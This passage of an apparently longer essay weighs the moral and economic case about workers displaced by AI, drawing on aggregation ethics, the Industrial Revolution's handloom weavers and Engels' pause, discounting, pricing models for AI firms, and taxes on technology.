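Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, took the idea much further. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, because they think five deaths are worse than one. But suppose the drug belongs to David, and someone tells him to give it up because five deaths would be worse than his. Taurek thought David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" For David, his own death is worse, and none of the five would lose more than one life. Taurek concluded that the numbers don't matter in themselves, and suggested tossing a coin to give everyone an equal chance. He held the same view of pain, writing that the minor headaches of many people do not add up to anyone's having a migraine.

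In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) questioned a step in this argument. Suppose a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek thinks the second stranger would be allowed to save his own arm, and infers that the bystander can't be required to save the life. The inference is doubtful, because the bystander's own arm isn't in danger. David may be allowed to favour himself, but a doctor with no connection to any of the six doesn't have that excuse.

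T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also focuses on individuals but doesn't rely on coin tosses. It holds that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that people can object to a rule only on their own behalf, and that a much larger burden outweighs a smaller one. Suppose we could spare ten million people slight discomfort by killing one man, Bob. The ten million can't add their discomforts together, so we compare Bob's death with one person's discomfort, and Bob's objection is stronger.

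*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Jones works at a television station, where equipment in the transmitter room has fallen on his arm, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, doubted that most people would agree.

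### Adding only comparable losses

Comparing people one at a time has an awkward result. If we can save either one person from death or a thousand people from permanent paralysis, the person facing death has the strongest objection, so we should apparently let a thousand people become paralysed. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a rule to avoid this without letting headaches outweigh a life. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out its steps:

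1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off she would be without help.
4. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count.

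Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, paralysis 60 and a mild headache 0.01. Suppose also that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A thousand cases of paralysis then add up to 60,000 and outweigh one death. A billion headaches would add up to 10 million, but none is strong enough to count against a death, so we save the life.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a reason for drawing such a line. We can sympathise with someone who would rather save herself from paralysis than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid a headache. The exact position of the line is hard to defend, because a claim just above it counts in full and one just below it counts for nothing. The approach still has supporters, including Mann (2026), who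 defends it as a middle way between always adding claims and never adding them.

### From headaches to deaths

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argued that no such line is defensible. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but billions of mild headaches are surely worse than one mild sprain. In the same way, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and we can continue through worse injuries until some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. If each item in this series is worse than the next, then the first is worse than the last, so some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

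We could avoid this conclusion by rejecting a step in the chain, for example by claiming that one death is worse than any number of mutilations. But Norcross points out that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

Alternatively, we could deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A must be worse than C. Norcross illustrates the consequence with a driver who can send a runaway trolley down any of three tracks. It will kill one person on the first, break a million people's legs on the second, and give ten billion people headaches on the third. If the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches are worse than the broken legs, and the death is worse than the headaches, then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera, 2017) argues that Voorhoeve's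 rule requires cyclical choices like these, and that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the resulting problems fails.

In *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. One possible problem is that a chain of slightly worse injuries might get ever closer to death without reaching it. Norcross could try to avoid this problem by listing a few dozen particular injuries, but his critics could then reject one of the steps between them.

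Even if the chain holds, it shows only which outcome is worse. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can agree that ten billion headaches are worse than one death and still think it wrong to kill a person to prevent them. Norcross aims his argument at consequentialists, who judge actions only by their outcomes. It doesn't show that the citizens of Omelas may torture a child.

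His other evidence comes from everyday life. Many people think it is sometimes right to raise a speed limit, even though a few people will die for the convenience of many drivers. *Headaches* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of coal miners, some of whom will die horribly so that everyone else can have heating and electricity. Few people feel obliged to give up electricity because of this. But miners are paid for the danger and can look for other work, whereas the child in Omelas had no choice.

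### Before and after we know who loses

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) makes a similar argument using small risks. Suppose five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying. We would expect about five deaths, which is worse than one. But most people would accept such a risk to avoid a day-long headache, for instance by driving to a pharmacy. So it is better for all five million to take the risk than to have headaches. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches.

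The philosopher Johann Frick would reject the first step, because he thinks we should judge a risk by what it means for each person before anyone knows who will lose. Each of the five million then has only a tiny complaint, while someone who is certain to die has an enormous one. His view easily justifies vaccines and roads. Its drawback is that it favours saving one known person over preventing five deaths among people we can't identify.

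Endörfer tests this approach with air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths but never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling debris. If we judge complaints by each person's risk beforehand, each of these people has a smaller complaint than a traveller who would lose air travel, so flights may continue. But debris will almost certainly injure someone, and we can expect about ten victims. If we judge complaints by what will happen to people, each victim's complaint outweighs any single traveller's, so we should ban flights unless something reduces the harm.

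Compensation could do that. Suppose $500,000 would fully repair the harm to Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. If we judge only beforehand, paying everyone under the flight paths 50 cents is as good as promising $500,000 to each victim, because both are worth 50 cents per person on average. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents. Defenders of Frick's approach can answer that we also have a duty to help injured people. Endörfer replies that if this duty is generous enough to repair the harm, judging by the victims' complaints would permit air travel too. If it covers only emergency care, Jeb is left much worse off than he needed to be.

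The choice between the two approaches matters less for AI than for air travel, because the risks are much larger and some people already know they are exposed. In the extreme scenario for 2030, about 8 in every 60 people who would have had cognitive jobs without AI are out of work, and the 60 together earn about a fifth less than they would have without it. An accountant therefore has a serious complaint even before she knows whether she will lose her job. A schoolchild who hasn't chosen an occupation has a weaker complaint, since AI leaves total labour income about the same.

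Jeb's case is still relevant to how a government should distribute payments. If 8 in 60 people lose their jobs, and each loses $60,000 a year, replacing their income costs the same as paying all 60 people $8,000 a year. A government that paid everyone $8,000 and told the unemployed they had already received their share would treat them as Jeb is treated under the 50-cent payment.

### How far AI resembles Omelas

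In *The Utopian Basement*, Gomel discusses an SFGate opinion piece that used Omelas to attack technology billionaires over jobs lost to AI. She rightly rejects the analogy because losing a job is nothing like the child's torture. She also argues that technology entrepreneurs resemble the people who walk away, since they are heading towards something unknown. But she overlooks that people who leave Omelas go alone and give up their own comfort, whereas a company that automates office work changes the lives of millions of other people.

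The two cases also differ in whether the benefit requires the harm. In Omelas, the child's misery makes everyone else happy. In the extreme scenario, the extra output comes from AI doing tasks more cheaply, and an accountant's poverty adds nothing to it. If she found a better job the next day, her old firm would save just as much money. The winners from AI couldn't claim that helping the losers would destroy the gains, as the citizens of Omelas can about helping the child, because repaying every worker who loses would take 6 to 7 percent of GDP in an economy that has grown by a third. Raising the money would reduce output somewhat, but probably by much less than the whole gain. Leaving the losers in poverty would therefore be harder to justify by its benefits, though it would do far less harm to each of them than Omelas does to the child.

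Money can also repair much of the harm, though for some people a replacement income wouldn't make up for everything they lost with their work.

Office workers are somewhere between the miner and the child in how far they accepted the risk. They chose their occupations, and many of them use AI themselves. But most made that choice before anyone could have warned them, and they got no extra pay for the risk. They also can't avoid it by refusing to use AI, since their employers and customers will decide whether to replace them.

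The losers in the extreme scenario make up more than half of the labour force, so they aren't few. This strengthens the case against AI in one way, because anyone who adds up the gains must also add up the losses.

Much then depends on how much each person gains. Suppose that losing a livelihood has a strength of 20 on the scale where death is 100, and that 10 million people lose theirs, while 300 million people each get a small saving with a strength of 1. Adding these up gives 300 million for AI and 200 million against. Under Voorhoeve's rule, with the same one-tenth threshold, the small savings don't count, so the livelihoods take priority. If AI also led to new medicines, the lives saved would count, but there would have to be more than 2 million of them to outweigh the livelihoods. Cancer, for example, kills about 10 million people a year worldwide, so a treatment that prevented a quarter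 of those deaths would save enough lives within a year.

This argument supports automating office work only if developing the medicines depends on that automation. A country could use AI to develop drugs while taxing or slowing its use in accounting. AI companies might answer that their business customers pay for the models that scientists use. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that businesses must adopt AI as fast as they can.

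Higher wages for other workers are also more than a trivial gain. If a cleaner's raise is as large as an accountant's pay cut, the cleaner's claim is stronger under Voorhoeve's rule because she is poorer. An unemployed call-centre agent has a stronger claim than either.

### Losing to a better competitor

Voorhoeve's rule is about whom to help when we can't help everyone. Most people think harming someone needs a stronger justification than failing to help them, so it matters whether a company that takes an accountant's customers harms the accountant in the morally important sense.

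John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that fair competition wrongs nobody. He observed that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive exam benefits from other people's disappointment. But he held that the losers have "no right, either legal or moral" to protection from this kind of suffering, and that society should interfere only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. The same reasoning seems to apply whether an accountant loses clients to a cheaper accountant or to a cheaper machine.

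However, Mill's reason was that people are generally better off when they may compete freely. This reason depends on the consequences of competition, so it would be weaker if competition from AI left most workers poorer. Mill also thought that the losers could have a claim on the government even when nobody had wronged them. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he described workers who lose their livelihoods to machinery as "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". He thought that protecting their interests was one of the most legitimate things a legislator could do.

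Philosophers who write about legitimate expectations ask when people are entitled to rely on things staying as they are. Rawls held that these expectations come from the rules of just institutions. If a pension scheme's rules provide a payment after 30 years of contributions, someone who has contributed for 30 years is entitled to it. No rule of the labour market guarantees demand for accountants, so an accountant can't claim that anyone owes it to her.

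The philosopher Alexander Brown argues in *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* (2017) that people may have such a claim against a public body if it was responsible for creating their expectations. New York's taxi drivers are a good example. The city limited the number of taxi permits and sold some of them itself, and by 2014 a permit cost about $1 million. Prices collapsed after Uber and similar companies entered the market, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy permits were ruined. The drivers had no right to stop people from using Uber, but they had a reasonable complaint against the city.

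By this standard, some office workers have better claims than others. Someone has some claim on the government if she took out a government loan for a degree that officials were promoting as a safe route to a job, or retrained for an office job on a public employment agency's advice. Her claim is weaker if she only assumed that her occupation would last. A government might owe people with legitimate expectations early warning, a gradual change or help with retraining, without owing them a veto over new technology.

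Protecting people's expectations can be unfair to those who never had much to expect, since a well-paid accountant would have a larger claim than a cleaner. This is a good reason to limit how much a government compensates people for disappointed expectations.

### People whose work trained the systems

Writers and artists have a complaint that accountants usually don't, because AI companies trained their systems on books and pictures, and some of these systems now compete with the people who made those works. In this respect, artists are more like the child in Omelas than other workers are, since the benefit depends on their work, although it doesn't depend on their becoming poor.

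Mill's exceptions may apply if a company obtained the work dishonestly. Authors sued Anthropic after it downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on the authors' books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

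The settlement compensated authors for piracy, so an author whose sales had collapsed because of AI got no more for a book than one who had lost nothing. Alsup took a view close to Mill's, comparing the authors' worry about competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more rival writers. Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected this comparison two days later. He pointed out that a company can use a model to produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity, and he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal for that reason.

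The moral argument for payment doesn't depend entirely on copyright law. If a company earns billions from a system that would be much worse without other people's work, it seems fair for those people to get a share. But each person's contribution is tiny, even though all of them together are essential. If AI companies divided $10 billion a year equally among 100 million people who had written something useful online, each would get $100, which might be a fair share but would hardly replace a lost livelihood.

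Payment can also change how much work AI replaces. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' pictures alongside pictures made by an AI system trained on the creators' work. The model has two creators, one better than the other, and a creator who earns too little leaves and takes her training data with her.

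This example applies the model's rules to made-up numbers. One hundred customers have tastes spread evenly between the two creators' styles. A picture by the weaker creator is worth $60 to the customer whose taste it fits best, and a picture by the stronger creator is worth $80. Both are worth less to customers with other tastes. An AI picture fits every customer's taste exactly and is worth $70 to each of them. Creators receive 40 percent of the revenue from their own sales, and the weaker one leaves if she earns less than $320. If the platform has to pay for training data, the creators also split 40 percent of the AI revenue equally.

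| | No payment for training data | Payment for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' pictures | $40 | $75 |
| Price of AI pictures | $70 | $70 |
| Pictures the weaker creator sells | 20 | 0 |
| Pictures the stronger creator sells | 40 | 5 |
| AI pictures sold | 40 | 95 |
| Weaker creator's income | $320 | $1,330 |
| Stronger creator's income | $640 | $1,480 |
| Customers' total surplus | $1,000 | about $12 |
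| Platform's income | $4,240 | $4,215 |

Without payment for training data, the platform has to keep the creators' prices low enough for the weaker creator to make a living from sales. Otherwise she would leave, and the AI system would get worse. When she earns enough from her data, the platform no longer needs her to sell pictures. It then raises the price of the creators' pictures and sends nearly everyone to the AI system, where it can charge customers the full amount a picture is worth to them. The creators earn more, but customers lose almost all their gains, and the weaker creator no longer sells any pictures.

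In this model, compensation protects creators' incomes but not their occupations. A creator who cares only about money would welcome it, but one who wants people to choose her pictures would have mixed feelings. Luo and colleagues also find that if the platform pays creators according to how much their data improve the AI system, those whose data add little may earn too little to stay.

The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. A photographer on a platform that needs a steady supply of new pictures may have that power, especially if many others leave with her. A novelist whose book a company has already used to train a general chatbot usually doesn't, because leaving her publisher won't remove the book's influence from the chatbot. Without payment, she lacks the protection that the weaker creator has in the economic model, and AI can take her readers whether or not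 the company pays her. In her case, the economic model gives little reason to oppose payment.

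## When the losses come first and the gains later

So far we have mostly judged AI at one date, the start of 2030. But a new technology can hurt many people for decades and still make nearly everyone richer in the end, so our conclusion may depend on the date we choose. If the gains take long enough to spread, many of the people who lost will die before the gains could reach them.

### Engels' pause

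Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known example. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living). The last row of the table combines his two periods.

| Period | Output per worker | Average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| 1780–1900 | +177% | +150% |

An observer in 1840 would have concluded that workers had gained little from sixty years of growth. By 1900, wages had risen almost as much as output. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English workers.

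During the pause, most of the gains went to owners of capital. Allen estimates that profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late 18th century to more than 40 percent in the middle of the 19th. He argues that factories, cities and machines all needed investment while capital was scarce, so its owners earned high returns. They invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 the country had enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. The population was also growing quickly, so much of the investment went into equipping additional workers. When Allen removes population growth from his simulation, the pause disappears.

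Allen argues that wages could not have kept up with productivity, because owners needed the extra income to pay for the investment. If he is right, the early workers' losses helped produce their grandchildren's gains, which makes these workers more like the child in Omelas than like an accountant who loses her job to AI. But his model assumes that people save only from property income. Better-paid workers could have financed the same factories if they had saved as much as the owners did, though poor families would have found that hard.

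### The dispute over wages

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) corrects both of Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840. Crafts calculates that output per worker rose 39 percent by Allen's method, and that wages rose 18 percent by Allen's price index. Other estimates of wage growth are much higher. The economic historian Gregory Clark puts it at 46.5 percent, and a more recent series based on men hired by the year gives 35 percent. If Clark is right, wages grew faster than output per worker over the whole period.

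Allen replies that some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that even Clark's series shows wages pausing for part of the period. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the higher estimates, but he doubts that workers' share of national income fell. If a worker makes 20 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 20 shillings, and earns 10, his share is half. If better machines then let him make 40 yards but the price of cloth halves, the cloth still sells for 20 shillings and he still earns 10. His share hasn't changed, and he can buy no more bread than before, although he makes twice as much cloth. Crafts thinks something similar happened in Britain, where exported goods such as cotton became much cheaper. By his estimates, labour's share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

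He also questions the baseline. Britain's population grew so fast between 1770 and 1820 that, by the pattern of earlier centuries, real wages should have fallen by about 25 percent, but they rose by about 12 percent. Workers may therefore have been much better off than they would have been without industrialisation, even though their wages grew slowly.

### The handloom weavers

None of these averages shows what happened to the workers whom machines replaced. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces what happened to the cotton weavers. Spinning was mechanized before weaving. In the early 18th century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, so many former spinners took up handlooms, and weavers working at home earned good money until about 1800.

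Handloom weavers' pay then fell from about 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, while cotton factory workers continued to earn about 120. By 1820 the weavers' real wages were about a quarter of their peak. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

The number of handloom weavers still rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed near that level into the 1830s, so someone who counted only jobs would have missed the disaster. Power-loom factories employed just 11,000 weavers in 1820, there was little other work nearby, and many weavers disliked factory discipline.

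Power looms probably don't explain the whole fall in weavers' pay. Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813, and pay had already dropped a long way by 1815. Weaving was easy to learn, and the many people who entered the trade must also have pushed pay down. Office workers could face the same combination if AI reduces demand for their work while new graduates keep applying for it.

A weaver who was 25 in 1806 would have been 59 in 1840 and 69 in 1850, when Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity began to spread more widely. Most weavers of his age would have died by then. Life expectancy at birth in England and Wales was 41.1 years in the 1810s and 41.2 in the 1860s, according to Bank of England slides from 2018. It rose slightly in both towns and countryside, but so many people moved to the unhealthy towns that the national average hardly changed.

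### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He believed that if a machine replaced some stocking makers, the money that had paid their wages would employ them elsewhere. Two years later he changed his mind, in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

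His new argument used the example of a capitalist who has £20,000, with £7,000 of it in buildings and tools and £13,000 set aside for the year's wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replace the wages and leave him a profit of £2,000. One year he has half the workers build a machine, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual profit, he has £5,500 left for wages. He is as rich as before, but he can pay less than half as much in wages.

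Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error", but he still opposed discouraging the use of machines. He argued that they make goods cheaper, so capitalists can save more and eventually hire more people, and that capital will leave a country that rejects them. He also thought that inventions usually spread gradually, which would reduce the harm.

In his example, workers lose because total output falls when the machine is introduced. AI could hurt workers even while output grows, as happens to cognitive workers in the extreme scenario.

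Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and served on a committee on poor relief, so he would have heard a great deal about it. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and he had read a similar theoretical argument several years earlier.

### Why wages eventually rose

Acemoglu and Johnson don't think higher productivity was enough to raise wages. They also emphasise new kinds of work and workers' growing power. From the 1830s, and more widely after 1850, railways and heavy industry created jobs that hadn't existed, and manufacturers needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Before 1832, fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Later governments extended the vote and allowed unions to negotiate over pay and conditions.

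In Allen's explanation, wages rise once there is enough capital, even without new kinds of jobs or stronger unions. If he is right, the gains from AI may spread in time without either of these. Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation implies that the gains could be delayed indefinitely unless companies find new uses for workers and workers can bargain for a share. British history doesn't clearly favour either explanation, because capital, new occupations and workers' rights all grew in the same decades.

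### How far the comparison with AI holds

Korinek and colleagues' model gives Allen's explanation some support, because average wages end up much higher when capital responds strongly to higher returns. But their extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, and Acemoglu and Johnson consider new tasks most important. Crafts doubts that the Industrial Revolution is a useful precedent at all. He finds that productivity grew slowly and labour's share stayed fairly stable during that period, whereas the fear about AI is that productivity will surge and labour's share will collapse.

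The speed is also very different. At the average pace Allen gives for 1780 to 1840, output per worker took about 45 years to rise by a third. In the extreme scenario, AI adds that much to GDP by 2030. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) presents a July statement warning of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. More than 200 economists and AI researchers initially signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. Korinek, one of its organisers, who is on leave at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but "AI may give us only a few years." The statement is a judgement about what AI may do.

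Faster change leaves less time to retrain or to build new institutions, but it could also shorten the wait for the gains. Unlike most of the weavers, an accountant who loses her job at 45 might live to see incomes rise widely. That would help her only if some of the gains reached her, through a new job, her savings or government payments.

### Discounting later gains

Economists usually compare costs and benefits in different years by discounting the later ones. Suppose a technology costs today's workers $100 billion and will give other people $300 billion in forty years. The present value of the gain is $300 billion divided by (1 + r)^40, where r is the yearly discount rate.

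| Discount rate | Present value of the gain | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $201 billion | +$101 billion |
| 4% | $62 billion | −$38 billion |

The same technology passes at 1 percent and fails at 4 percent. The verdict changes at about 2.8 percent.

One of two different reasons for discounting is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people in forty years will be 2.2 times as rich. An extra dollar for them then counts as much as 45 cents does today if inequality aversion is 1, and about 21 cents if it is 2.

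This reason for giving later gains less weight applies only if the people who gain later are richer than the people who lose now. If AI eventually helps a poor farmer in Malawi at the expense of an American accountant, the farmer's gain should get extra weight even if it arrives forty years later. The reasoning also limits Tyler Cowen's case for growth, because each additional dollar is worth less to future people as growth makes them richer.

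The other reason is that the gain comes later. Discounting for this reason, which economists call pure time preference, reduces the weight of future welfare itself, not just future money. At 1 percent a year, a death in forty years counts about two-thirds as much as a death today. At 3 percent, it counts less than a third as much. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and many philosophers agree, since when someone is born seems no better a reason to give her pain less weight than where she is born.

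Economists have defended a small discount rate because humanity might not survive to enjoy the later benefits. Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference because without it, people alive today might have to make enormous sacrifices for the many generations after them. The British Treasury's 2022 Green Book includes both kinds of discounting in its standard rate of 3.5 percent. Two percentage points are for rising incomes, one is mainly for the risk of catastrophe, and half a point is for pure time preference.

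I would be misleading to treat a low discount rate as the more compassionate choice for everyone.

A low discount rate gives more weight to people in the future, which makes it easier to justify ruining people now. With no discounting, even a small permanent fall in the price of shirts would eventually outweigh everything the weavers lost. A high rate protects today's losers only by giving less weight to people who come later. Whatever the rate, the calculation adds up gains and losses across different people, even though a weaver who died in 1835 got nothing from the wages of 1900.

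### The victims of delay

Slowing down a fast change that hurts people can hurt others, even if it seems cautious. Suppose AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, and a government's restrictions make it arrive two years late. About 200,000 people die whom the treatment would have saved. They lose more than an accountant who loses her job, even though nobody can name them in advance and their families may never know that an earlier treatment was possible.

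The numbers could be large. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His company would profit from such progress, and nobody knows whether he is right. But discounting weakens the argument only slightly, since even at 4 percent a year, a death two years from now counts about 92 percent as much as a death today.

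The economist John Cochrane objected more broadly to the July statement. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes him as glad that no policymaker had tried to "steer" the development of the steam engine. He thinks governments that act before they understand AI will block its benefits, as he believes they did with nuclear power. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, answered that AI companies are now trying to replace people and that someone has to redirect them towards helping workers.

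Cochrane's warning about ignorance is reasonable, because a government in 1810 could hardly have predicted which machines would matter. But the steam engine is less reassuring than he suggests, because its long-run benefits don't show that Britain had to leave the weavers in poverty. Parliament could have supported them without stopping any looms.

Delay alone also protects few workers. If careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, a five-year delay lets only one in eight retire before the change arrives. The rest benefit only if they or their governments use the time to prepare. The case for delay is therefore stronger where AI replaces many workers and does little for anyone's health than where it mainly speeds up medical research.

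### How a socially minded firm should release AI

AI companies also affect the pace of change through their prices, since a cheaper system replaces workers sooner. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, ask what a company should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Their rule is

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

P is the price, and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. M summarises the company's aims, and a company that cares only about profit has M = 1. If a unit costs $50 to supply and ε is 3, that company charges $75. With M = 0.5 it would charge $60, and with M = 0 it would charge $50 and make no profit on the sale.

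Four considerations determine M:

- Profit pushes M towards 1.
- Efficiency pushes M towards 0, because some customers would pay more than the AI costs to run but less than the profit-maximising price.
- Distribution raises M if the AI competes with poorer workers and lowers it if the AI competes with richer ones.
- Stability raises M, because the company wants to avoid cutting people's wages below their previous level. It counts losses as percentages, so a $5,000 cut matters more for a cashier than for a surgeon.

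Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 US occupations. For each, they imagine a single company with an AI system that does the same work at half the cost of labour. Workers leave the occupation at a rate of 4 percent a year. A company that cares about society would give up $1 of profit for $2 of benefit to others, and one that cares about stability would give up $1 of profit to raise displaced workers' wages by $2. The weights for richer and poorer households come from the US tax system.

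The table shows the markup over cost, and the resulting price of work that used to cost $100.

| What the company cares about | Markup at release | Price at release | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | $66 | 50% |
| Profit and efficiency | 15% | about $58 | 20% |
| Profit, efficiency and distribution | 14–15% | $57–58 | 20% |
| Profit and stability | above 32% | above $66 | 50% |
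| All four, low-paid jobs | 33% | about $67 | 20% |
| All four, high-paid jobs | 15% | about $58 | 20% |

An AI company with no competitors keeps its price high and sells too little, which protects workers at customers' expense. Because efficiency matters most, Lehr and Restrepo conclude that the company would usually help society most by charging less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach the opposite conclusion, that there is too much automation, because their model has many competing employers instead of a single AI supplier.

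Even with ten times as much concern for distribution, the markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers rises by only about one percentage point, which is surprisingly little. This is partly because low-paid workers often live with people who earn more. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid workers, but their households are on average at the 42nd percentile of income, since many have a partner or parent with higher earnings. Also, many of the poorest households have no earnings for AI to reduce.

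Stability justifies a gradual release because it matters less over time. When the AI system first appears, many people still depend on the occupation, so a higher price prevents a lot of disruption. As workers leave, fewer wages remain to protect, while the benefits of a lower price grow as customers use more AI. A company with all four aims therefore starts with a high markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers and lowers it over time. For AI that replaces high-paid workers, the markup rises slightly because the company faces less competition from human workers as they leave.

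The short run may last a long time. If 4 percent of the remaining workers leave the occupation each year, half of the original workers are still in it after 17 years. Under the model's formulas, a markup that starts at 33 percent is still about 30 percent after five years and 25 percent after 17.

Even the cautious company protects workers only a little. In the model, AI and people do interchangeable work, so a worker's wage falls to the price of the AI. A cashier who earned $100 would earn about $67 if the company pursued all four aims and $58 if it ignored stability. Lehr and Restrepo assume that workers leave at the same rate whatever the company charges for AI, and they don't count lasting losses of earnings or health after people change jobs. Including these losses would strengthen the case for a slower release.

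Competition would also strengthen it. If several companies sell similar AI systems, prices are already close to cost, so lowering them further would achieve little. With five identical companies, the part of M that comes from profit and efficiency falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and concern for workers becomes the main reason to change the price. But a company that raised its price alone would probably lose customers to its rivals without saving many jobs.

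## Whether the gains reach the people who lose

A government, unlike a single company, can slow AI down across a whole market. Many economists would advise it instead to let firms use AI wherever it produces more, then share the larger total through taxes and benefits. This is the strongest defence of putting output first, because economists who make it can accept that distribution matters and argue only that limiting technology is a poor way to improve it.

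### Maximise first, share later

Suppose an accountant earns $90,000, an AI system can do her work for $30,000, and she could find another job that pays $50,000. A government could protect her salary by banning the system. If it allows the system, her firm saves $60,000 and she loses $40,000. The government could then tax the firm $40,000 and give her the money. Her income would be the same as before, and the firm would be $20,000 ahead.

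The theoretical basis for this view is the second welfare theorem. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) states that competitive markets can produce any such allocation if society first redistributes what people own. Achieving more equality therefore doesn't require interfering with prices or production.

The second welfare theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes there are no large economies of scale, but AI has them because training a model is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing. It also relies on transfers that don't depend on anything people do, but under real tax systems people can pay less by earning less.

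Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that the flaws of taxes don't justify redistributing by other means. They were writing about legal rules, such as one that makes rich drivers pay higher damages after an accident. A rule that takes more from people as they earn more discourages earning, just as an income tax does, but it also distorts the behaviour it regulates, for example by making rich drivers too cautious. An income tax can take the same amounts from the same people without that second distortion. By the same reasoning, a ban on automated bookkeeping would be a wasteful way to move money from rich clients to poorer bookkeepers.

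This argument works best when a rule affects everyone with the same income in the same way, but AI affects them differently. An accountant and an electrician may both earn $70,000 before AI lowers the accountant's pay and raises the electrician's, and the government can't use an income tax to single out the people whose pay AI changed. To compensate the accountant, the government has to know what she would have earned without AI, and she has a reason to blame AI for any loss.

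If raising each dollar of tax revenue costs the economy another 50 cents in lost work and investment, giving the first accountant her $40,000 uses up the firm's entire saving. She also gets the money only if the government makes the payment, and the firm can replace her without waiting for that.

### A tax on the technology

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, study a government that can tax income, but not at different rates for different occupations, and can also tax firms that supply a new technology, such as robots. They find that the government should usually tax these firms, because a tax on robots changes wages before the income tax applies. If using fewer robots narrows the gap between high and low wages, the government can achieve the same distribution of living standards with an income tax that discourages work less. The drawback is that firms use fewer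 robots than would maximise output. At the best tax rate, the loss from a small further increase would equal the gain.

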